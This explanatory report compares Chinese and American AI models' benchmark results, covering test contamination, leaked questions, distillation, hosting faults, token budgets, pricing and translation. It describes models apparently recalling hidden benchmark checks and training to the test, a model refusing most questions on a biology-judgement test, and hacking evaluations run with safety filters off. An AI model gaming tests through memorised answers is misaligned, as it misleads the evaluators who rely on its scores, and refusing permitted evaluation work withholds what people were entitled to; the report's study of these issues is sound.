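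The study also examined finished models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which grades each task with checks that the model can't see. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and the hidden checks require each voice to stay within a certain range. The instructions don't mention ranges, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges when the researchers prompted it to list its instructions. Textbooks print standard vocal ranges, so this match could be a good guess. But K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on nine of 63 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on one. Schaeffer and Räuker, whose work the study repeated, had found that K3.1 Pro kept following such a rule even after they rewrote the task to contradict it.

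K3.1 Pro's first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Artificial Analysis's tests may therefore be partly due to recall. It is impossible to say how much, and the GAIR study did not run the same check on any American models.

Another method is to change familiar tasks slightly. MaxxBench alters 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the correct solutions to match. In the GAIR study, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the altered ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The MaxxBench paper also reports sharp drops for many agents. Some of the altered tasks may just be harder, which would also lower scores.

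Western models fail contamination checks too. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) collects results from 2024 studies of seven multilingual tests. Small versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral's 7B model and Google's Gemma 2 each showed contamination on at least six of the seven. Those models are old, but the tests are similar to ones evaluators still use. Reddy M and Karmakar hid words or answer options in MMLU questions, asked six leading models to fill them in, and found signs of memorisation on 72.5% of the questions. DeepSeek-R1 stood out because it rebuilt part of the missing text in 76.6% of cases but never reproduced it exactly.

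Training on leaked questions is hardest to detect in the most capable models. Most detectors look for signs that a model has memorised a question and its answer. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that reasoning models instead learn from long worked solutions, which developers keep private. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer instead of training it to reproduce a text. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this makes existing detectors ineffective, so a model that passes them may still have trained on the test.

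### Fresh questions: AIME 2024 and 2025

A new edition of an exam has questions that older training data can't contain. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, is held every February, and developers often report scores on it. An informal analysis from 2025 used Artificial Analysis's tests to compare how 19 models did on the 2024 and 2025 exams.

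Almost all the models did worse on the newer exam, although human contestants did about 4% better on it. The seven Chinese models lost 21% of their score on average, and the 12 Western models lost 10%. MiniMax-M1 fell from 84.7% to 61.0%, and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 from 89.3% to 76.0%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 88.7% to 87.7%. There were exceptions on both sides, as Alibaba's Qwen3 lost just two points and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 lost nine.

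The analysis gave a p-value of 0.09. If Chinese and Western models did not really differ, a gap at least this large would appear about 9% of the time by chance. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%.

The result depends on how one measures the fall. OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped from 15% to 6%, which is only nine points but a relative fall of 60%, and this raises the Western average when falls are measured in relative terms. Measured in points, the groups are further apart. The Chinese models fell by an average of 13.7 points and the Western ones by 4.5, and a t-test that allows for unequal variances gives a p-value of about 0.01. That looks much stronger, but choosing a measure after seeing the data makes it easy to find a small p-value. The seven Chinese models also come from only four companies, so they are not seven independent pieces of evidence.

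Two other groups had tested models on both exams, and their results support the pattern less well:

| Average relative fall, AIME 2024 to 2025 | Artificial Analysis | GAIR | Vals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 21% | 19.4% | 11.2% |
| Western models | 10.4% | 15.6% | 10.8% |

The analysis attributed these smaller gaps to the weaker models in the other two sets. That may be right, and with only the top models in Artificial Analysis's set, the gap was still nine percentage points. But the original result was the largest of the three, so a cautious reader would take the range, from almost nothing to 11 points, as the finding.

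The comparison also can't show why a model's score fell. Many of the models came out after February 2025, so their developers could have trained on the newer exam too. A small drop may mean that a model had learned general methods or that it had seen both sets of questions. Close equivalents of some 2025 questions were online before the exam, which would make all of the drops too small. The models date from 2025 or shortly before and are several generations behind Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

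### Public and private tests

An analysis published online in 2026 compared results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. It divided each benchmark into score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and noted when the first closed model and the first open-weight model reached each level. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several levels on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 reached the same ones on 20 January 2025, so each of those levels counts as a gap of 4.3 months.

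Across about 110 such pairs, open-weight models trailed by 8 to 10 months on the private tests and by 4 to 6 months on the public ones. Both gaps were smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and have grown since. The analysis compared open-weight models with closed ones, but counting only Chinese open-weight models barely changed the results for the period after mid-2024.

Leaks would produce this result, because developers can train on public questions and not on secret ones. But the two groups of tests also measure different things. The private ones include FrontierMath's very hard mathematics, METR's long software tasks and the ARC-AGI puzzles, while the public ones include older exams such as MMLU and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. If Chinese developers had put more effort into exam questions than into long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, their lag would be longer on the private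 tests even without leaks. All three benchmarks classed as reasoning tests in the analysis were private, so its results can't separate the effect of the kind of test from the effect of secrecy. The same doubt applies to DeepSeek V4 Pro's poor result on CAISI's PortBench.

Hosting could also affect scores. Some evaluators send private questions only to providers that promise not to store them, so they often test Chinese models through an outside company instead of the developer. If that company set up the model incorrectly, the model's scores would drop on private tests but not on public ones.

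Developers supplied many of the public scores, including about 70% of those for GSM8K, where settings varied. Generous testing may therefore partly explain why the public gap is short. Evaluators also tend to run more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives the closed side more chances to reach a level first by luck. The writers ran one of the 17 benchmarks themselves, and they had Claude Opus 4.7, a closed American model, first decide which pairs to accept. They reviewed its decisions and overruled some, always to accept more pairs.

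Some training to the test is probably part of the explanation, since it easily raises scores in experiments. But the extra lag of roughly four months on private tests doesn't measure the size of the leak. When CAISI, Epoch AI and others mix public and private tests, the lag they find depends partly on the mixture.

### Leaks on the American side

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to a large fraction of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI's contract barred it from revealing this until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model in late 2024, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who would see them. Epoch AI later said it should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and Epoch AI said it kept a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, but its lead mathematician said that set was still being developed.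 He believed OpenAI's reported score of 25% for o3 was genuine, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on unseen problems.

Nothing Epoch AI disclosed shows that OpenAI trained on the FrontierMath questions. A company that holds the questions could still use them to choose between versions of a model, which would also raise its score, though more slowly than training on them. FrontierMath was one reason the Epoch Capabilities Index put Kimi K3 further behind than Artificial Analysis's index did, so any advantage OpenAI gained on that benchmark would make the Chinese lag look longer than it is.

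The coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI have a similar problem. Models receive the grids as numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours. Yet Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote about "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while reasoning, the correct colour code. They conclude that its training data included plenty of ARC material. This was allowed, since the ARC Prize Foundation publishes training puzzles. But they worry that the public and private puzzles are so alike that heavy training on the public ones raises scores on the private ones. They could not say how large the effect was or whether Google had intended it.

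ARC Prize forbids the companies whose models it tests from keeping the puzzles in its semi-private set, but it concedes that some may leak over time.

### DeepSeek's rise on ARC-AGI-2

If Chinese models did well only on leaked public questions, they should have stayed far behind on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set. They started there, though so did everyone else. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the test in March 2025, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.3% and OpenAI's o3-mini 0.0%. In the spring of 2026 CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro at 46%, using a slightly different scoring method. ARC Prize's own results since then show a steep climb:

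| Date (2026) | DeepSeek model | DeepSeek's score | Best American score by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% | 92.5% (GPT-5.6) |
| 13 August | V4 Pro 0813 | 61.3% | 92.5% (GPT-5.6) |
| 10 September | V4.1 Flash | 72.9% | 95.0% (GPT-6) |
| 17 October | V4.1 Flash 1017 | 78.1% | 95.0% (GPT-6) |

The gap shrank from 31 points to 17 in under three months, partly because a model at 95% has little room to improve. In terms of odds, the American lead still fell, but by less, from a factor of about 7.8 to about 5.3. ARC Prize had scored Claude Opus 4.6, from February, at about 69% and GPT-5.5, from late April, at 85%. DeepSeek's October score falls between them, so it lags by roughly six to eight months on this test.

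The set can also be used to check directly for leaks. ARC Prize calibrated its public and semi-private puzzles to be about equally hard, so a model that had memorised the public ones should do clearly better on them. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) lists results puzzle by puzzle. At maximum effort the model solved 72 of the 120 public puzzles (60%), almost the same as its 61.4% on the semi-private set. With only 120 puzzles in each set, this check would miss a difference of several points. It would also miss a leak that affected both sets equally.

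DeepSeek's models could have improved because they became more capable, or because DeepSeek trained them on ARC-style puzzles, as Chollet and colleagues suspect other developers of doing. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, for DeepSeek or for Google.

On ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in which models have to work out how to play unfamiliar games, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 scored only 5.8%, while GPT-6.2 scored 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%. But two other American models, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark Open, scored only 10.1% and 0.4%, so the large gap on this test is between three American companies and everyone else. The gap also opened very recently. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% in July, about three months before DeepSeek's model scored 5.8%.

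### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many questions, stores its answers and worked reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar text. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models, whose terms of service forbid customers to use the outputs to build competitors.

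Distillation can lift test scores more than general ability if the training questions resemble the tests. In Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR experiment, Olmo 3 learned from worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5 and gained about 20 points on MuSR without improving on the other story test. Answers from a stronger teacher raised the score further. A teacher that has seen test questions could also pass them on in its answers without the student's developer knowing. Distillation from a wide range of real work, however, could make a model more capable in general.

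OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Both companies compete with the firms they accused and have an interest in attributing Chinese progress to copying. They hold the account records, which outsiders can't inspect.

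DeepSeek told the scientists who reviewed its R1 paper for *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages, which contain text written by other AI systems. *Nature* published these replies in September 2025. The denial covers only R1, a model from early 2025, and does not address Anthropic's later accusation.

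Even if the accusations are true, they don't show how much of any Chinese model's score comes from distillation. Finding out would require comparing the same model trained with and without the American outputs, which only the developers could do.

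## Are both sides tested under the same conditions?

Evaluators rarely test Chinese and American models under identical conditions, and the differences don't all favour the same side. They can download most of the leading Chinese models and run them on their own machines or rent them from a host, but mistakes in either set-up can lower the scores. They can use the leading American models only through a commercial service, which usually works as intended but doesn't let them see what happens inside. CAISI has published enough detail about its tests for readers to follow a run from start to finish.

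### One test run

To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI ran it on cloud servers with Nvidia H200 and B200 chips. It used the settings DeepSeek recommends, including the system prompt, the amount of randomness in the answers and the highest reasoning level. The American models also ran at high settings, "xhigh" for GPT-5.5 and "max" for Claude Opus 4.6.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) gives more detail. CAISI downloaded the weights of both Chinese companies' models from the sharing site Hugging Face instead of using the companies' own services or an outside host. It then had to choose whether to store each weight, which is a number, in 16 bits (FP16) or round it to eight (FP8), which halves the memory needed. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in FP8 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers.

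| Condition in CAISI's July tests | Chinese open-weight models | American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Cloud servers that CAISI controls | Cloud services that sell access |
| Who chooses the precision | CAISI | The service |
| Agent software | Inspect's standard agent | Inspect's standard agent |
| Token budget per task | The same for every model | The same for every model |
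| Safety filters around the model | None added | Off for ability tests, on for safety tests |

To check its installation, CAISI reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2 it also reproduced a score on the 2026 AIME mathematics exam. These checks rule out a badly broken set-up, but they would miss a small fault. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, and CAISI's standard error for V4 Pro was 2.1 points, so a loss of three or four points could be mistaken for chance variation. The test also requires no tools, so a model could get a normal GPQA score on a server that garbled its tool calls, then fail on PortBench or the hacking tasks. V4 Pro's ordinary result on SWE-Bench Verified, which does require tools, makes a large fault of that kind unlikely.

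### How hosting lowers a score

A badly configured host may make a model look weaker without producing an error message. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes such a case with Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model. vLLM is free software that many companies use to run open-weight models. An engineer ran K2 on Moonshot's own test of about 4,000 requests, many of which should lead the model to call a tool. K2 made 1,286 valid calls and no malformed ones on Moonshot's service, but only 218 valid calls on vLLM.

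Most of the failures occurred because vLLM discarded the setting that added a marker at the start of the model's turn. As a security precaution, vLLM discards settings that a model's files don't explicitly declare. Without the marker, K2 often continued the conversation in plain text instead of answering, and the software recorded a normal finish. An evaluator who saw only the scores would have concluded that K2 was bad at using tools.

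After Moonshot corrected its files, valid calls rose to 1,007 according to the post's final table, or 971 according to its text, but more than 300 were still malformed. Moonshot's service also uses software, not included with the weights, that stops the model from calling tools the user hasn't offered and tidies up the record of earlier calls. Even a careful evaluator that runs the model on its own servers may therefore be testing a slightly worse product than Moonshot sells.

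Moonshot later found that such problems were widespread. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, its Kimi team traced many odd benchmark scores to users choosing the wrong settings, but also found large differences between its own service and other hosts. Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so it gains if customers distrust rival hosts, but it published most of its checking software, which lets those hosts test the claim themselves. The full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. It includes a mathematics exam with very long answers, because short tests can miss memory faults and damage from low precision.

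*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The six versions compressed to lower precision scored on average 5.5 points below the 13 full-precision ones on MATH-500, a mathematics test, and 9 points below them on AIME 2025. A general-knowledge test showed no difference. Hosts sometimes sell the compressed versions under names such as "Turbo" and sometimes don't mention the compression. The hosts may differ in other ways too. The paper is also inconsistent about the widest gap on AIME, which is 9.5 points in its table and 12.5 in its summary. Since gpt-oss-120B is American, the problem comes with open weights and not with Chinese models in particular.

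The software used to run a model can also change its score. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five small open-weight models on the same type of chip, at the same precision and with randomness turned off, and changed only the program that ran them. They compared five such programs with a standard reference on four benchmarks. The best and worst programs were typically about three points apart, but the gap exceeded five points in seven of the 20 pairings of model and benchmark. In the worst case, a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1 scored 78.5% on school mathematics with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for home computers.

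Some programs scored higher than the reference and others lower. The ranking of the models stayed the same in 19 of 20 comparisons, largely because the models were far apart in ability. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, about a hundredth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, so the study can't show how big the effect is for frontier models. A three-point difference would matter little in CAISI's hacking results but a good deal on GPQA-Diamond, where V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were one point apart.

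Hosts also differ in how much text they accept and how they handle errors. In Gao and colleagues' tests, hosts of gpt-oss-120B could reliably handle up to 90,000 to 130,000 tokens, depending on the host. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied hosts of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and other models in late 2025 and found that a host could officially support a standard interface and still return wrong error codes, empty messages or fields in an unstable format. They did not measure accuracy, but an agent working through a long task can easily hit a limit or an unreadable reply, and an automatic scorer may count that as the model's failure.

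Evaluators can't always find out what they are testing. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's chatbot arena, says the arena aims to use full-precision models but acknowledges that some hosts may serve compressed ones without saying so. With closed models, the arena's operators cannot tell whether an answer comes from the model alone or from extra software around it. The arena also ran open-weight models without a system prompt at first, while the closed ones came with their makers' default instructions.

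Poor hosting probably makes the measured Chinese lag somewhat longer than it really is, since most leading Chinese models are open-weight and any hosting fault makes them seem weaker. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. The risk is greater for evaluators who rent access to the models than for CAISI, and some rent because they won't send private questions to the Chinese developers.

### Effort, prompts and token budgets

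Developers tend to test their own models at full effort. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, pointed out that Moonshot ran every launch benchmark for Kimi K3 at the maximum effort setting, typically using far more tokens than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol do on similar tests. K3 came third on one set of word puzzles, but it cost more to run than Fable. K3's launch scores are fair evidence of what the model can do, but weaker evidence of what a customer would get for the same time or money.

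The wording of a prompt can affect scores as much as a new model generation. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence estimate. With this prompt, GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99%, about level with GPT-5.5. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without it, so an evaluator who had skipped Z.ai's documentation could have reported a clear American lead. CAISI's use of the prompt counts against the suspicion that it handicaps Chinese models.

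The token budget is harder to make fair. CAISI's equal budgets count some tokens more heavily than others:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × new input + 0.02 × total input

The last term is small because an agent's harness sends the whole history back to the model at each step. If a model writes 300,000 tokens and the harness sends it 15 million, of which one million are new, the weighted count is 300,000 + 230,000 + 300,000 = 830,000. This is within PortBench's budget of one million.

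The same token budget affects models differently. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%, and newer models gained more than older ones. At 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent frontier model could handle hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. At 50 million, it could handle tasks that take a skilled person about four hours. In its work on simulated networks, UK AISI found gains of up to 59% between ten million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

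If the strongest American models make the best use of extra tokens, a low token limit therefore tends to make their Chinese followers look closer than they are. The limit made little difference, at least on the short hacking tasks behind UK AISI's estimates of four and five months. When UK AISI raised it from 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 50 million and used a larger set of tasks, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same older American models. The simulated company network test, which produced the seven-month estimate, already allowed 100 million tokens.

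Giving each model the same amount of money would be a different test from giving each the same number of tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the simulated company network cost UK AISI the equivalent of about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro. UK AISI did not test whether that many attempts would make up for V4 Pro being the weaker model.

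### The July test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced the model. The test shows several of these problems.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: tasks in which the model took full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated company network: average step reached | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
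| Simulated company network: complete attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, gives partial credit for each stage of turning a software flaw into a working attack. Kimi scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. All 41 flaws are in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, so the scores are good evidence of a model's ability to attack V8 but much weaker evidence of its ability to do other kinds of hacking.

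Kimi didn't take full control in any of the 41 tasks, while the American models succeeded on about half. Chance can't explain that gap, because Kimi would be unlikely to fail every task if its true success rate were above about 9%. Its result for complete attacks on the network is less certain, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Kimi is still probably the less reliable attacker, but ten runs are too few to show by how much. Even a low success rate could be dangerous, because an attacker who succeeds one time in ten has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 attempts. The simulated network has no active defenders, so the rate against a real company would be lower.

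The institutes could not run their usual set of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not describe. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so the institutes presumably could not run their own copy. Because of these limits, Kimi's overall hacking score rests on ExploitBench alone. Moonshot has since released the weights, as TechInformed reported. UK AISI had said it would then test K3 the same way as GLM-5.2, but by late November its list of publications contained no such test.

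The figures also depend on which set-up CAISI used. On 8 July CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. Two weeks later, the joint assessment gave it 24%. The difference is more than twice the standard error, which suggests that the software or settings changed, but neither document explains it. In the earlier report, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Claude Mythos Preview 57.2%. If those scores are even roughly comparable with Kimi's 32%, Kimi was not far behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, two American models released that spring, but well behind Mythos Preview.

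For the joint test, the institutes ran the American models without the separate filters that companies use to watch conversations with closed models and block some of them. Companies also train these models to refuse dangerous requests. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 tests, which also left the filters off, every model kept its trained refusals. Moonshot's safeguards didn't stop Kimi from attempting the attacks.

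Switching the filters off is right if the aim is to compare ability, because a blocked request doesn't show what the model could have done. But the public can't use the versions that produced the American scores, so the test doesn't show whether a criminal would have got more help in July from Kimi or from the filtered American models.

Testers without government connections have to use the filtered models. Mowshowitz cites results on GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of judgement in computational biology, where Kimi did better than he expected and Claude Fable 5 refused most of the questions. An evaluator has to either count such refusals as failures, which understates Fable's ability, or leave Fable out.

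### Which model is cheaper?

CAISI's finding that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks depends on how it chose GPT-5.4 mini. It excluded every American model that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI then compared the average cost of the tasks that both models solved. It left out PortBench because the method can't yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems in the GPT-5.4 mini run.

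The price filter arguably determines much of the result in advance. Once CAISI had removed the expensive American models, V4 Pro could not look much cheaper than the one that was left. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 instead, because the two were equally good at hacking tasks. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less.

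CAISI's choice is defensible because a buyer who is content with V4 Pro's ability has no reason to pay for an expensive American model if a cheap one is about as good. But CAISI filtered by price per token, and a model with expensive tokens may need fewer of them. Comparing only tasks that both models solved also leaves out the money spent on failed attempts. Gao and colleagues include that money by dividing a model's cost per question by its accuracy, which gives the cost per correct answer.

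The prices themselves don't identify a cheaper model. CAISI listed these, in dollars per million tokens:

| | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.74 | 0.0145 | 3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.75 | 0.075 | 4.50 |

Cached input is text that the service has already processed, such as the earlier steps of an agent's work, and services charge less for it. V4 Pro costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input and about a fifth as much for cached input. Take a job with ten million input tokens and one million output tokens, and assume that both models use the same number:

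| Share of input that is cached | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20.88 | $12.00 |
| 50% | $12.25 | $8.63 |
| 90% | $5.35 | $5.93 |
| 99% | $3.80 | $5.32 |

GPT-5.4 mini and V4 Pro cost the same when about 85% of the input is cached. The break-even point falls as answers get longer, because V4 Pro's output is cheaper. If a model writes half as much as it reads, V4 Pro is cheaper once 46% of the input is cached, and if it writes as much as it reads, V4 Pro is always cheaper. On price, GPT-5.4 mini therefore suits a company that wants summaries of new documents, while V4 Pro suits one that runs long coding sessions.

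Prices also go out of date quickly. UK AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at $1.19, less than it would have been at the May prices even if every token had been cached, so DeepSeek had apparently cut its prices by July. In September 2025 CAISI had reached the opposite conclusion about an earlier DeepSeek model, finding that American models did similar work for about a third less, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

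### Testing American models from China

Chinese evaluators have a harder time testing American models than CAISI has testing Chinese ones. OpenAI began blocking developers' access from mainland China in July 2024. Anthropic already excluded China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere. These rules apply to customers generally, so they also affect anyone in China who wants to run a benchmark.

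The restrictions don't stop all testing. SuperCLUE's November round included models from Google and OpenAI. An evaluator in China might get access to these models through a partner abroad or a reseller. Using a reseller creates the hosting problems described above even for a closed model, because the evaluator can't be sure which model answered or with what settings.

Only the American companies and their cloud partners can run Claude or GPT on their own servers, so a Chinese evaluator has to reveal its private questions to the company it is testing. CAISI can avoid this with DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models by running them itself. A Chinese evaluator is also unlikely to get versions with the safety filters switched off, without which it could not repeat the July hacking test on equal terms. It can freely download and run Western open-weight models, such as Mistral Large 4 and gpt-oss-120B, but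 those models do not lead the rankings.

Blocked access doesn't explain every gap in Chinese testing. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, runs one of the country's main AI safety benchmarks with an industry alliance. The tests described in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* covered Chinese models. CAICT works with Chinese developers on Chinese safety policy, so it might well concentrate on their models even if it had access to Western ones.

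Access to closed models can also disappear for evaluators outside China. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An evaluator that relied on ordinary commercial access could not have started or repeated a test of those models during the withdrawal. Evaluators that have downloaded a model's published weights can rerun an old test years later, because neither the developer nor a government can take back their copies.

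## Does the language of the test change the ranking?

Switching a test from English to Chinese usually changes models' scores more than their ranking. Chinese models improve relative to Western ones mainly on questions from Chinese exams, which test local knowledge as well as language. A ranking based on Chinese-language tests therefore depends heavily on where the questions came from.

### Three reasons for a lower score

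A model may score lower in Chinese because it understands the language less well. For example, a school mathematics problem might say that one glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that price. The arithmetic is the same in any language, so if a model solves the problem in English but misreads a correct Chinese version, its weakness is in Chinese rather than mathematics.

A model may instead lack local knowledge. Asked how many penalty points a Chinese driver gets for running a red light, it could understand the question perfectly and still not know the answer, and it would probably fail in English too. American content causes the same problem in reverse. For example, MMLU, the English exam behind many translated tests, has a section on American history.

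The translation may also be wrong. In one German version of the glasses problem, the translator wrote that *each additional* glass costs 60% of the price. Ten glasses cost $40 under the English wording and $32 under the German one, so a model that reads the German correctly is marked wrong.

Translating an English test is therefore not enough. It keeps the American content and adds a new source of error.

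### How much of the gap is bad translation?

The glasses problem comes from MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators put into ten languages. In the Google study *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested did worse in Chinese than in English. They then retranslated the questions that most strong models had failed, reworded 22 unclear questions in the English original, and improved the software that extracts the final number from a model's reply.

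| Model | English, original | Chinese, original | English, corrected | Chinese, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 94.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6 | 93.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 99.6 | 99.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.8 | 94.8 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 98.4 |

Nearly all of the gap disappeared. DeepSeek's models had lost about as much in Chinese as the American ones, so the developer's home language made no visible difference. However, the correction method favours a small gap, because the researchers kept revising questions until models could solve them, which may have made some questions easier as well as more accurate.

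The software that reads the models' answers can matter as much as the translation. French speakers write two thousand as 2.000, and a program that expects English punctuation misreads it. Fixing this error alone raised GPT-5's French score by about ten points.

Translation errors tend to lower every model's score without changing the ranking much. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, examined English tests machine-translated into European languages. Models were 6 to 8 points less likely to answer a question correctly when its translation contained an error. When the researchers estimated eight models' scores without the errors, the ranking barely changed. The study did not cover Chinese.

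Evaluators increasingly use AI models to translate tests, which can hide a real gap between languages. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), 25 models answered the same questions in English, in a human translation and in an AI translation. They scored higher on the AI translation than on the human one in all 23 pairings of test and language, though only 12 of the differences were statistically significant. On Belebele, a reading test, average accuracy was 98.8% in English, 97.7% in the AI translations and 94.1% in the human ones. The models probably did better on AI translations because these stay close to the English wording. People who write naturally in Chinese may therefore get worse results than scores on AI-translated tests would suggest. *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which used questions from the PISA school tests in 43 languages, also found accuracy on machine translations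 no lower than on human ones.

Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, checked 228 questions from OpenAI's Chinese version of MMLU against the English originals and found that two, both in world history, were entirely different questions. Other translation faults depend on the target language. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes how translating a question separately from its answer options can give away the answer through grammatical gender. This problem does not arise in Chinese, because its nouns have no gender.

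### Tests written in Chinese

Chinese researchers released two large exams in 2023, C-Eval and CMMLU. Both contain real Chinese exam questions on subjects such as history, literature, traditional medicine and traffic rules. The C-Eval paper argues that English tests favour the knowledge of the regions that produce them, a fair complaint about MMLU.

The exams also cover Chinese politics. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, found sections on Party ideology in both. One question asks for the only source of Hong Kong's "high degree of autonomy", and the correct answer is authorisation by the central government, a position Beijing has stressed since 2014. A model that answered with the 1984 treaty between Britain and China would lose the mark. Another question, from a mock civil service exam in Hebei province, is nominally about logic but asks the candidate to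 refute an argument for Taiwanese independence.

Political questions don't necessarily favour Chinese models. In C-Eval's results, ChatGPT scored higher on Party ideology than a model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). A model can learn the official answer from its training text, whoever built it. The China Media Project sees the tests as evidence that Chinese developers want to build official politics into their models, but it concedes that benchmarks don't shape models and that nobody knows how much influence these two tests have. One Chinese forum calls C-Eval easy to cheat on, which is plausible because its questions came from the public internet.

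Newer tests also use local exams. INCLUDE, which covers 44 languages, has 545 Chinese questions from regional exams. Lin and colleagues gave six models these questions and the 228 translated ones from MMLU. Both tests were in Chinese:

| Model | Developer | Translated MMLU | Chinese exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | 80.3% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 78.4% | 78.2% |
| deepseek-chat | DeepSeek | 76.7% | 84.5% |
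| Qwen-Max | Alibaba | 72.7% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 67.4% | 64.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | 61.2% | 57.2% |

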